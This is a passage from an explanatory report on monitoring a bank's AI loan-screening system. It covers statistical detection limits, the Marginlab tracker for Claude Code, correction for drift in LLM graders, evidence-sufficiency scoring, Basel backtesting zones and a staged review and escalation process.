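If the true baseline is exactly 58%, the pass rate over 655 trials has a standard deviation of √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.93 points. A change is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or 3.8 points. The fall of 4 points is just large enough (p ≈ 0.04).

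But Marginlab had to estimate the baseline too. If it also used 655 trials for that, the variances of the two estimates add, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44/655), or 2.74 points. The limit then rises to 5.4 points, and the fall is not significant (p ≈ 0.14). If the baseline came from many more trials, the correct limit would be closer to the earlier, lower one, and if it came from fewer, the correct limit would be above 5.4 points.

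A commenter made this objection in the discussion reproduced by frontpage, arguing that Marginlab seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two figures. The limits Marginlab published later have the same problem unless the baseline was estimated from far more data. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists these limits as 13.8 points for 50 trials, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. If the baseline were also estimated from 50 trials, the daily limit would be about 19 points. The two longer-term limits are slightly too low even for a known baseline, since the binomial formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points at a pass rate of 58%. Marginlab also tests for daily, weekly and monthly changes, which adds false alarms.

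Both tests of the January fall assume that the trials are independent, but Claude Code attempted the same 50 tasks repeatedly. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analysed repeated attempts by agents on a different benchmark and found an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, which is the share of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the correlation were the same for Marginlab's tasks, and the baseline used those tasks too, the higher limit would shrink from 5.4 points to between 2.4 and 3.8, and the fall would become significant.

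For a claim about programming in general, the correlation instead increases the uncertainty. The 655 trials would give only as much information as about 60 to 90 separate tasks, and the pass rate would have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. The January figures are therefore weak evidence that Claude Code got slightly worse at these 50 tasks, and almost no evidence about its performance on other work. If Marginlab published the result of every attempt at every task, others could compare the results task by task, as the McNemar test does.

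### Could a known fault explain the fall?

In the Hacker News thread about the tracker, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team said the company had introduced a fault in the harness, the software around the model, on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This does not necessarily confirm that the tracker had worked.

The fault could have affected at most three daily runs, or 150 of the 655 trials. If Claude Code solved 58% of the tasks on all the other days, it must have solved only about 40% on those three to bring the average down to 54%. The limit for 150 trials is 8 points, so a fall of more than 17 points should have been obvious on the chart. One commenter mentioned a score of 50%, apparently for a single day. If Claude Code had scored 50% on all three days, the fault would explain 1.8 points of the 4-point fall. The fault may explain part of the fall but probably not all of it,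 and the rest could be chance.

A co-author of the older SWE-bench criticised the tracker in the same thread for using so few tasks and testing them only once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores, and pointed out that overloaded servers could affect a single run. Others objected that a tracker ought to detect slow or overloaded servers, because customers experience them too. A tracker meant to show whether the model has changed should average out the server's bad hours, but one meant to measure what customers get should test during the hours when they work and report those hours separately.

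In an earlier Hacker News exchange, Marginlab's makers acknowledged that their daily intervals were "quite large and not super useful at the moment" and said that weekly figures were more sensitive. They also explained that testing 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 if they paid per request, so they used a $200-a-month subscription. The co-author's plan requires 30 to 60 times as many trials. This would reduce the daily limit from about 14 points to between 1.8 and 2.5, but would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task.

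Another commenter suggested testing an openly available model alongside Claude Code as a control. If that model's scores also fell while it ran unchanged on Marginlab's own computers, the cause would probably be the test. The control would add to the cost, and its scores would also vary by chance.

One of the faults Anthropic found in spring 2026 was that it had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from 4 March to 7 April. On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that the status of Marginlab's tracker was "Nominal". The tracker may have missed the change, but it isn't clear whether Marginlab used the default setting or how much the setting affected its 50 tasks.

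The instruction to keep answers short, which caused a 3% drop on one of Anthropic's evaluations, was in force only from 16 to 20 April. The tracker could complete about 250 trials in those five days, giving a detection limit of about 6 points even with a known baseline. Detecting a 3-point fall 80% of the time would take about 2,100 trials, or six weeks. Anthropic explains that a third fault affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. An automated test that never pauses for that long would miss the fault no matter how many tasks it ran.

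### What the remedies cost

If the bank pools four weekly runs of 200 files, it has 800 decisions and a 92% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, compared with 30% for a single run. Four separate weekly checks already have a 77% chance of at least one alarm, so pooling adds less than the comparison with a single run suggests. The bank also has to wait four weeks for the average, and a change that begins in the fourth week lowers that average by only a quarter of the full amount. With 20 files a week, it would take 40 weeks to collect 800 decisions. A CUSUM would detect the same fall in roughly 17 weeks on average, though that figure assumes a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for 20 files.

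Exact intervals prevent the bank from overstating what a small sample shows. If the system matches all 20 files, the usual formula gives an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error, which 20 files cannot justify. The exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly and gives a 95% interval from 83% to 100%. For 18 matches out of 20, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 103%, while the exact interval runs from 68% to 99%. Because the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible accuracy, its intervals are often wider than necessary, and a bank that uses them as limits will miss more changes.

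### Using earlier knowledge

Bayesian methods combine new results with a prior, which represents what the bank believed beforehand. Suppose a new version of the vendor's model matches 15 of 20 files, or 75%. The bank wants to know the probability that the version's true accuracy is below the harm limit of 87%. If earlier versions were all close to 90%, the bank might use a prior worth 100 files, with 90 right and 10 wrong. Adding the new results gives 105 right and 15 wrong, for an estimated accuracy of 87.5% and a 41% probability that the version is below the limit.

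A more cautious colleague might think that earlier versions are weak evidence about this one and use a prior worth only ten files, with nine right and one wrong. With the same new evidence, the estimated accuracy is then 80%, and the probability that it is below the limit is 83%. With 150 matches out of 200 files, both priors would give a probability above 99%.

A prior lets the bank reach a conclusion from a small sample, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior. The committee should agree on the prior before the run and also calculate the result with at least one other reasonable prior. If the results lead to different actions, as they might here, the bank needs more files.

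### Charts that start without a baseline

A self-starting chart lets the bank begin monitoring after only a few runs. Douglas Hawkins proposed a self-starting CUSUM in 1987, and Quesenberry developed a related chart for individual values in 1991. The chart compares each new score with all the earlier ones and allows for the uncertainty in their average and spread. For a new score x after m earlier runs with average x̄ and standard deviation s, staff calculate

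t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m)).

If the system has not changed and its scores are normally distributed, this value follows the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Staff can convert it to the equivalent number of standard deviations on a normal distribution and apply the usual limit of three from the third run onwards.

In the bank's first record, the first eight runs average 180 files with a standard deviation of 4.34, and the system then matches 166. This gives t = −14/(4.34 × 1.061), or −3.04. With seven degrees of freedom, that corresponds to 2.35 standard deviations on a normal distribution (p ≈ 0.02), so the chart does not signal. It would have signaled if the score had fallen to 159 files. An individuals chart based on the ordinary standard deviation of the same eight runs did signal, but only because it treated a rough estimate as exact.

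The bank still has good reason to open a review in week nine. Its 85% threshold does not depend on those eight runs, and the p-chart's spread comes from the binomial formula. But if the bank had only the eight scores, it should consider the drop suspicious and run the files again.

A change can also become part of the chart's own baseline. If staff add week nine to the earlier runs and the system matches 166 files again in week ten, the second bad week looks more normal than the first, because t is only −1.91 and the p-value rises to 0.09. A self-starting CUSUM helps because it accumulates the two shortfalls, but it will also adapt to the change if the change began in the first few runs or the alarm comes too late. The bank should therefore leave a suspicious run out of the calculation until someone has reviewed it.

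### Stating what the bank will miss

The easiest remedy is to calculate in advance which changes the bank probably won't detect. With weekly runs of 200 files and limits at three standard deviations, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 9 points after one run, or about 5 points within four runs. A fall from 90% to 87% would take the system to the committee's harm limit, and about 30% of the time the bank would not notice it for a full quarter.

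The committee can respond by paying for more files, adding a CUSUM or accepting the risk. Without the calculation, its members might assume that three months without an alarm meant no harm had occurred. The bank should do the calculation before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss any change the chart missed as unimportant.

### Small groups of applicants

A reference set that is large enough overall may still contain very few files from some groups. Suppose 20 of the bank's 200 files come from applicants under 25. If the bank monitors accuracy on those 20 files separately, a single run would detect a fall from 90% to 85% only 2% of the time.

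Fairness checks that compare approval rates between groups have the same limitation. If about 60% of applicants are approved overall, the difference between a group of 20 and the remaining 180 must be about 23 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The true difference would have to be about 32 points for the bank to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A check can therefore show no significant difference even when the gap is large enough to matter a great deal to young applicants.

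The reference set does not have to contain each group in its natural proportion. With 100 files from each of the two groups, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 19 points, which is still large. It could make a more sensitive comparison by having the system decide each file twice, changing only the applicant's age. That would show whether the system responds to age directly, but not whether it treats young applicants worse because of something else in their files, such as a short employment history. To test for that, the bank needs more files from young applicants. Until it has them, it should report the interval for the gap instead of a pass.

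## When weak evidence should itself trigger a review

Adding files from young applicants would make the comparison between age groups more precise. It would not help if the agreed answers were out of date or the files no longer resembled current applicants. The score could then stay at 90% without reflecting the decisions the bank is making.

If the invented bank stops counting overtime as regular income but nobody revises the agreed answers, a system that ignores the new policy still matches 180 files, while one that follows it appears to have got worse. Incomplete records can also produce a normal score, as in the week when 20 files failed to load and the system matched 162 of the others. A change in the grader, the person or program that judges whether each decision is right, can have the same effect.

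The bank can avoid some of these problems by comparing live decisions with what happened later, but it has to wait for the outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. The paper calls this wait a blind period because the system keeps making decisions while nobody can measure how good they are.

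### Comparing loans at the same age

Some loans default early, so the bank learns a little during the blind period. But a six-month-old loan has had less time to default than an eighteen-month-old one. Lenders therefore group loans into cohorts, or vintages. Experian's *Vintage Analysis 101* describes a vintage as the customers who took out loans in one period, such as a quarter, and whom the lender follows through the life of each loan. dv01's *Historical vs. Loan Age vs. Deal Age Analysis Pages*, a help page for users of its loan data, explains how to line up cohorts by months since the loans began.

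The table shows what the invented bank knows at the end of September 2026. Each cohort's age runs from the end of the quarter.

| Loans opened | Defaulted after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| July to September 2025 | 1.5% | 3.4% | Not yet known |
| January to March 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

When the cohorts are compared at the same age, defaults have risen by half, from 1.2% to 1.8%. With 7,800 loans in each cohort, that means about 140 early defaults instead of 94. The difference is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A manager who looks only at the latest figure for each cohort sees defaults falling from 3.8% to 1.8%.

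Defaults in the older cohorts grew by factors of 2.2 and 2.3 between six and twelve months, which suggests a rate of about 4% for the newest cohort by twelve months. This assumes that borrowers in trouble default as early as they used to. If the bank had offered payment holidays in 2026, some defaults would come later. Experian notes that external factors such as property prices can make cohorts perform differently, so a bad cohort justifies a review but does not prove that the system caused the losses.

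### When the grader changes

To get faster results, the bank could have a language model grade a sample of live decisions every week. Suppose officers' checks show that this grader accepts 90% of correct decisions, its sensitivity, and rejects 90% of wrong ones, its specificity. If the loan system is right 90% of the time, the measured score is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the vendor updates the grader and its sensitivity falls to 85%, the measured score drops from 82% to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 77.5%, even though the loan system has not changed. The first product is the share of decisions that are correct and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted.

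A change in the grader can also hide a real decline. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 85% just as the grader becomes more lenient, accepting 94% of correct decisions and rejecting only 86% of wrong ones. The measured score is still 82% (0.94 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.15).

The bank can correct for grader error if it knows both rates. Let p be the measured score, θ the true accuracy, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the equation

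p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solves it for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders and estimates both rates from a set of cases that people have checked.

For the original score, the formula gives 0.72/0.8, or 90%. If the bank keeps using the old rates after the vendor's update, it gets 0.675/0.8, or 84.4%, and might open a review of a system that has not changed. With the new sensitivity, it gets 0.675/0.75, or 90% again. The correction therefore works only if staff keep the rates up to date.

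Estimating the rates adds uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 checked pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed the same throughout, and included the uncertainty in both rates in its final intervals.

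This uncertainty could be large for the bank. If the grader accepts 162 of 180 correct decisions in the checked set, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 85% to 94%. Even if the bank knew the specificity exactly, the corrected accuracy could be from 86% to 96%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, as it is for a poor grader. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, that value would be 0.2, and each point of error in the measured score would become five points in the corrected one. The bank also can't reuse the rates for a new version of its loan system unless the grader makes errors at the same rates on that version's decisions.

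Detecting a change in the grader is easier than measuring its accuracy precisely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has people label a fixed set of cases before monitoring starts, and the current grader regrades cases from it at regular intervals. The system under test doesn't affect this regrading, so only a change in the grader can shift the results. Li runs one alarm on the live score and another on the fixed set. Li attributes the change to the grader if the fixed-set alarm goes off first or soon enough after the live alarm, and to the system if only the live alarm goes off.

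Li tested the method when a grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash. In the main configuration, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method's verdict was correct in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new case, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged series.

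However, a fixed set can miss errors on new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can come to agree with people less often simply because the cases it grades have changed. If many applicants start earning money through delivery apps, the grader might misjudge their income every week and still do well on the fixed set. Officers therefore need to check some recent decisions too.

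Replacing a grader can also cause problems that adjusting the average score won't fix. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The newer Qwen version was more lenient, and there was only weak evidence that the newer Gemma version was stricter, so an organisation cannot assume that newer graders are harsher.

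Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls before using it. If its scores have shifted but kept their order, the organisation can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the organisation should rescore the old cases. If the grader no longer distinguishes good cases from bad ones, the organisation should not use it. Zhang and Yang settled the limits for this test after seeing some of their data. The Mistral version that failed on proposals worked on code reviews, so the bank would have to run the test on its own loan files.

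### A minimum for each component

The bank can set a minimum for each component of evidence quality by asking how much a defect of a given size could change its conclusion. The invented minimums below use the bank's baseline of 90%, threshold of 85% and harm limit of 87%.

| Component | What staff measure | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Reference files with a recorded decision | 195 of 200 | Five missing files leave the score uncertain by 2.5 points, half the distance from the baseline to the threshold |
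| Correct labels | Agreed answers that a second panel confirms each quarter without seeing them | 48 of 50 | At that error rate, 8 of the 200 answers would be wrong, which could move the score by 4 points |
| Reliable grading | Decisions the grader accepts in a fixed set of 200 | Within 5 of the usual number | A larger change would move the measured score by more than 2.5 points |
| Coverage | Live applicants who belong to a group represented in the reference set | 97% | If the system were right about 90% of these and wrong about everyone else, its accuracy would still be 87.3% |
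| Freshness | Time since the end of the newest cohort with six months of repayment data | 9 months | With quarterly cohorts, a longer gap means that the data are late |

The minimum standard for freshness is a maximum age. The limit for grading allows for ordinary variation, which would be about two decisions in 200 for the grader in *MM-ToolSandBox*.

These minimums depend on what the bank wants to conclude. A 20-point fall in accuracy would be obvious even with ten files missing, but showing that accuracy has stayed within two points of the baseline would require stricter minimums.

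### Averaging the components or letting the weakest decide

Averaging the components has the advantage of showing a gradual decline, and a single missing file cannot make acceptable evidence unacceptable. Separate minimums also create more alarms. If the bank missed each of five minimums by chance in 2% of weeks, and the misses were independent, it would miss at least one minimum in about five weeks of the year.

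Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, proposes a model that averages but partly protects against a weak component. It rates four components from 0 to 1. Completeness (C) is the share of decisions with known outcomes, and freshness (F) falls as those outcomes age. Reliability (R) is meant to show how accurately the evidence reflects what it measures, and representativeness (P) how well it covers current cases. The evidence score is

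S = A × (0.20C + 0.30F + 0.30R + 0.20P),

with weights that he chose for fraud detection. The multiplier is

A = min(1, C/τ_c) × min(1, R/τ_r),

where τ_c and τ_r are the minimums for completeness and reliability, normally 0.6 and 0.7 in his fraud settings. Evidence is sufficient if S is at least 0.8, degraded from 0.5 up to 0.8, and insufficient below 0.5.

The following table applies the formula to four invented cases.

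| Completeness | Freshness | Reliability | Representativeness | Evidence score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | Sufficient |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.83 | Sufficient |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | Degraded |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | Insufficient |

The multiplier works as intended in the last row, where too few outcomes halve the total. But it doesn't account for representativeness, so evidence that covers none of the current applicants still counts as sufficient in the first row. Solozobov allows organisations to add a minimum for every component, and the bank should do so.

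One study tested a model on 590,540 online transactions over 182 days. The evidence score fell from 0.52 after 30 days to 0.17 after 150, although the study had introduced no change. In a separate simulation, also without any change, the score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days. The study therefore suggests, as a hypothesis, that organisations check true outcomes more often than every 30 days.

That figure is largely due to the weak fraud model he used. If the other three components were perfect, ageing evidence would take 55 days to bring the score below 0.8 and could never bring it below 0.7. Reliability was low from the start because he measured it by the model's F1 score, which shows how well the model finds fraud without flagging too many honest transactions. He also lowered the reliability minimum from 0.7 to 0.15 for the test. With the usual minimum, the first evidence score would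 have been 0.13. Using F1 this way also means that a bank with excellent evidence that its model was poor would get a low evidence score, so it is safer to keep model performance separate from evidence quality.

Solozobov's papers are best read as proposals, because they are preprints by one independent researcher and build on one another. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) combines four of his earlier papers into a chain in which the monitoring depends on the sufficiency model, which in turn depends on his format for decision records.

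The bank should judge whether it can rely on a score by the weakest component, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, complete records from salaried applicants cannot show how the system treats self-employed ones. This rule raises extra alarms, but the bank can afford them because rerunning the 200 files costs only about $20. The bank can still plot an average of the components to watch for gradual decline, as long as nobody uses it to excuse a component that falls below its minimum.

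### A record is not always enough evidence

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this stricter rule to records of individual decisions by AI agents. A record is sufficient only if it covers every part of an investigator's question, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. The rule ignores parts that the question does not need.

He built 64 artificial cases from eight kinds of record, leaving eight cases complete and damaging the rest, for example by removing the approval or the policy in force. Then he tested simple rules for deciding whether a record was sufficient. A rule that accepted any case with a trace, a record of the steps behind the decision, wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 cases. A rule that accepted any correctly formatted record made the same number of mistakes. A rule that accepted any case with an entry in a ledger, such as a signed log, wrongly accepted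 half.

Two stricter rules made no such mistakes. One required four types of document, and the other ran a validity check designed for each kind of record. Solozobov's scorer also made none, but it classified only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly and was no better than the two strict rules on whole cases. He created the gaps himself and labelled the cases by fixed rules, so the 75% does not measure how often real records are insufficient.

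Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the bank's log contains her case score and the refusal but not the cut-off in force that day. The bank has a record of the decision but cannot show that it followed its own policy. Solozobov adds that a record can be enough to repeat a decision but not to judge it. The bank might feed in the same payslips and get the same refusal, yet not know whether it should also have asked for her tax return.

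### Indicators that do not need outcomes

During the blind period, the bank could monitor the applications and the model's predictions instead. Solozobov tested this on 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, a US lender, covering 2008 to 2018. He trained a simple credit model on the 2008 loans and never updated it. For each later year, four monitors compared the new loans or predictions with a fixed threshold. Two used the population stability index (PSI).

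| Monitor | Threshold | Weight | First crossed without an injected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in applicants' features (PSI) | 0.25 | 1/3 | 2009 |
| Uncertainty of the predictions (entropy) | 0.5 | 1/4 | 2009 |
| Change in the model's confidence (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.15 | 1/4 | 2011 |
| Change in case scores (PSI) | 0.25 | 1/6 | 2012 |

The severity level is the sum of the weights of the monitors that have crossed their thresholds. It was 0.583 in 2009 and 2010, when two monitors had crossed, 0.833 in 2011, when a third had, and 1.000 from 2012 onwards, when all four had. These figures come from the original data, with no injected change. The population of borrowers had really changed since 2008, but severity stayed at its maximum for seven years, so it could not show any further deterioration.

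Solozobov then injected three kinds of change, each growing stronger over the years. The first added random noise to three features, including income. The second added the same noise and also reversed the recorded outcome of 2% to 20% of the loans, so that some repaid loans counted as defaults and some defaults counted as repaid. The third left the features unchanged and reversed 3% to 25% of the outcomes.

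The noise raised the PSI for features by up to 1.84 and the PSI for case scores by up to 0.92, but it changed the severity level only in 2011. In 2013 it moved the other two monitors slightly back towards normal. These effects were measurable because the same loans were available with and without the noise. A working bank has only one version of its data, so it could not separate the effects of noise from natural changes as easily.

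The third change moved no indicator in any year, because the monitors use only features and predictions, and the change altered neither. For the same reason, the second change produced exactly the same readings as the first. This is an important limit. If a recession makes people with the same incomes and debts default twice as often, the applications and predictions look the same, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not help.

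These monitors can therefore show that the bank's evidence no longer covers its current applicants before repayment data is available. They cannot show that the system still works. For that, the bank needs officers' checks of recent decisions and, later, repayment data.

### Crossing the score with the evidence

The bank can now combine both tests in one rule. Staff first check each minimum, then the score, and look up the action.

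| | Evidence meets every minimum | Evidence misses at least one minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Score within its limits | The monitoring analyst accepts the run | The data manager repairs the evidence and repeats the run within two working days, and the bank treats the week as unmeasured until then |
| Score past a threshold | The head of credit models opens a post-run review within two working days | Loan officers check decisions near the cut-off by hand while the data manager repairs the evidence and repeats the run, and the head of credit models opens a review after two working days unless a sound run is back within the limits |

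The week with 20 missing files and 162 matches belongs in the top right cell. If the evidence falls below the same minimum two weeks in a row, the head of credit models should open a review even though the score looks normal. Otherwise the bank could go months without measuring anything.

A missed minimum matters only if it could change the conclusion. If the system had matched 140 of the 180 files that loaded, it could have scored at most 80% on all 200, even if it had got every missing file right. That week would belong in the bottom left cell, and the head of credit models should not wait for a repeat run.

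In the bottom right cell, weak evidence may not be the only problem. Under Li's rule, staff blame the grader when both alarms go off close together, because a changed grader makes the live score untrustworthy. But a vendor might update the grader and the loan system's language model in the same week, so after repairing the grader, staff should regrade that week's live decisions and see whether the score is still low.

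## From a trigger to review, gating and correction

A trigger specifies who must act first. At the invented bank, the head of credit models must open a review within two working days. The bank also has to decide what happens to the system in the meantime and when it can return to normal operation, since SR 26-2 and similar guidance leave both decisions to the organisation. It should make them before a problem arises, for the same reason that it set its thresholds in advance.

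### A ladder of responses

The table shows one possible set of responses, from mildest to most severe. The roles and figures are invented.

| Response | When | Who decides, and how fast | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | The score is below 87%, the lowest in the baseline, but has crossed no threshold | The monitoring analyst, the same day | The next run scores 87% or more |
| Review | A score has crossed a threshold | The head of credit models, within two working days | The head finds and removes the cause, or repeat runs show no fall |
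| Hold changes | A review is open | The head of credit models, on opening the review | The review closes |
| Restrict use | Repeat runs confirm the fall, and it affects certain kinds of application | The head of lending, within one working day (loan officers then decide those applications by hand) | The system passes a gate for those applications |
| Return to an earlier version | The review traces the fall to a new version | The head of credit models, within one working day | A later version passes the gate |
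| Suspend | Repeat runs average below 80%, or no sound version is available | The chief risk officer, the same day | A version passes the gate and the risk committee approves a restart |

Staff can skip steps on the escalation ladder. If the system matched only 120 files, the chief risk officer should hear about it that day. An unchanged system would trigger a note about three times a year, which takes almost no work. Holding other changes also takes little effort, and it keeps the review simple. If a colleague rewrites the prompt while the head of credit models is looking for the cause of a fall, nobody will know which change explains the next score.

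The severe steps work only if the bank can carry them out. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to decide an application by hand. If the bank suspends the system and receives 1,000 applications a week, officers need 333 hours a week to decide them, which is about nine full-time jobs. If 15% of applicants receive one-off bonuses and officers decide only those applications by hand, they need 50 hours a week. To be able to roll back the system, the bank also has to check regularly that the vendor still offers the earlier version.

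Dai and colleagues propose similar escalating steps for AI systems that act on their own. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the operator narrows what the system may do. If the breach persists, the system falls back on a more conservative policy, and if high risk continues, a person must authorise each commitment. They want operators to log the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason each time. They have not tested this design.

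*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises the deadlines for reporting a serious incident under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. A provider has 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if somebody dies and 15 days otherwise. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a loan screener that discriminates unlawfully could fall under the 15-day deadline once the rules apply to it. The bank's reviewers should therefore check early whether an incident is reportable, rather than wait until they have found the cause.

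### The Basel zones

Bank supervisors have used graded thresholds with published error rates since the 1990s. Banks that trade in financial markets may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Each day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors look at the latest 250 trading days and count the exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than the estimate. A sound model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

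The table rearranges the error rates from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Coverage is the true share of days on which the loss stays within the model's estimate.

| True coverage | Green (0–4 exceptions) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
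| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors penalised every model with five or more exceptions, they would penalise 10.8% of sound models. If they waited for ten, they would miss 77.9% of the models that cover only 97% of days instead of 99%. That shortfall matters because, if trading results are normally distributed, a sound model's loss estimate is almost 25% higher than that of a model with 97% coverage. The committee therefore rejected a single threshold and matched the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence.

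In 1996, a bank's capital requirement was at least three times the risk its model estimated. In the yellow zone, supervisors could raise that multiplier by 0.40 for five exceptions and by up to 0.85 for nine. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. Assuming a normal distribution, the estimate must rise by about 13% to reach 99%, which is why the multiplier of 3 rises by about 0.40.

The Basel Committee did not want to punish banks for bad luck, so a bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase in its multiplier, but it had to prove that its model was sound. It had to document and explain every exception, and results for separate trading units could help locate the problem. If an overseas office had reported its positions incorrectly, the increase applied. If markets had suddenly become more volatile than almost any model could predict, the supervisor could be lenient. In the red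 zone, the multiplier rose by 1 automatically, and the bank had to start improving its model immediately.

The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 text but kept the zones and their boundaries. Its *Internal models approach*, in effect since January 2023, renames the yellow zone amber. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone, so the largest increase is still one third. A day counts as an exception if the bank cannot calculate either its estimate or its result, so a bank cannot avoid an exception by losing the data.

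Individual trading desks now have limits too. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year against the 99% estimate, or more than 30 against a 97.5% estimate, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standard method. A desk can also lose its model if the model's daily profits and losses do not track those from the bank's full pricing systems. Returning to the model is hard, because the desk must reach the green zone on that test and have stayed within its exception limits for the past 12 months.

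The Basel ladder is slow because a model with 97% coverage takes about 167 trading days, or eight months, to produce five exceptions. The error rates assume that exceptions are independent, although a market crisis can cause several in a week. The Basel Committee lets supervisors leave models in use during such a crisis while banks update them, but only if the circumstances are extraordinary and affect several banks.

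The invented bank can borrow the method, but it has to recalculate the numbers because an unchanged loan screener falls below 85% only about once every two years. Under the committee's boundary rule, the yellow zone would begin at the second crossing within 52 weeks and the red zone at the fifth. An unchanged system has about a 9% chance of reaching the yellow zone in a given year. The bank should still review every crossing, but counting them lets it catch a fault that reviewers have dismissed as chance several times in a row.

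### A review, step by step

A review should begin by checking the measurement, because a fault there can make every later step pointless. Drug makers face the same problem when a batch fails a laboratory test, since either the batch or the test may be at fault. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (FDA, 2022), sets out an order of investigation. The agency adds that much of the guidance may also help with results that are merely out of trend.

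Suppose the head of credit models reviews the bank's results for week nine, when the system matched the agreed answers on 166 files instead of the usual 180. Staff first confirm that all 200 files loaded and that nobody has edited the agreed answers. They also recount the matches in the stored outputs from week eight and get 174 again, so the counting program has not changed. The FDA wants laboratories to make such checks before they throw away the material they tested. It lets a firm blame the laboratory only if an investigation clearly establishes what went wrong there.

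Next, staff repeat the run under a rule the bank fixed beforehand. The rule might require exactly two more runs, one the same day and one at the usual hour the next day. If the two runs average fewer than 175 matches, the review continues. An unchanged system would fail this test about 4% of the time, while one whose accuracy had fallen to 85% would fail about 91% of the time. The two repeats match 168 and 165 files, an average of 166.5, so the fall is probably real.

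The rule leaves the first score out of the average because that low score triggered the review. Including it would make an unchanged system look worse than it is. The FDA also tells firms not to average a failed result with its retests, because the average can hide differences between the individual results. If a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount, results of 89%, 90% and 91% have a passing average of 90%, although the retests tend to confirm the failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the test is unreliable. The bank should therefore report all three scores.

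Normal repeats would not prove that the first score was a mistake. The vendor's servers may have malfunctioned that day, which would also have affected the live applications the system decided then. In another of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests close to 99%. A firm may release that batch only after a full investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory, and it must keep the first result on record.

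Staff then split the result by type of case. Suppose 30 of the 200 files include a one-off bonus. The system usually gets 27 of them right but now gets only 13, while it still gets 153 of the other 170 right. This points clearly to the bonuses. But with many categories, as with many indicators, one is likely to look bad by chance. Staff can guard against this by using the week-nine results to choose the category and then testing it on the two repeat runs.

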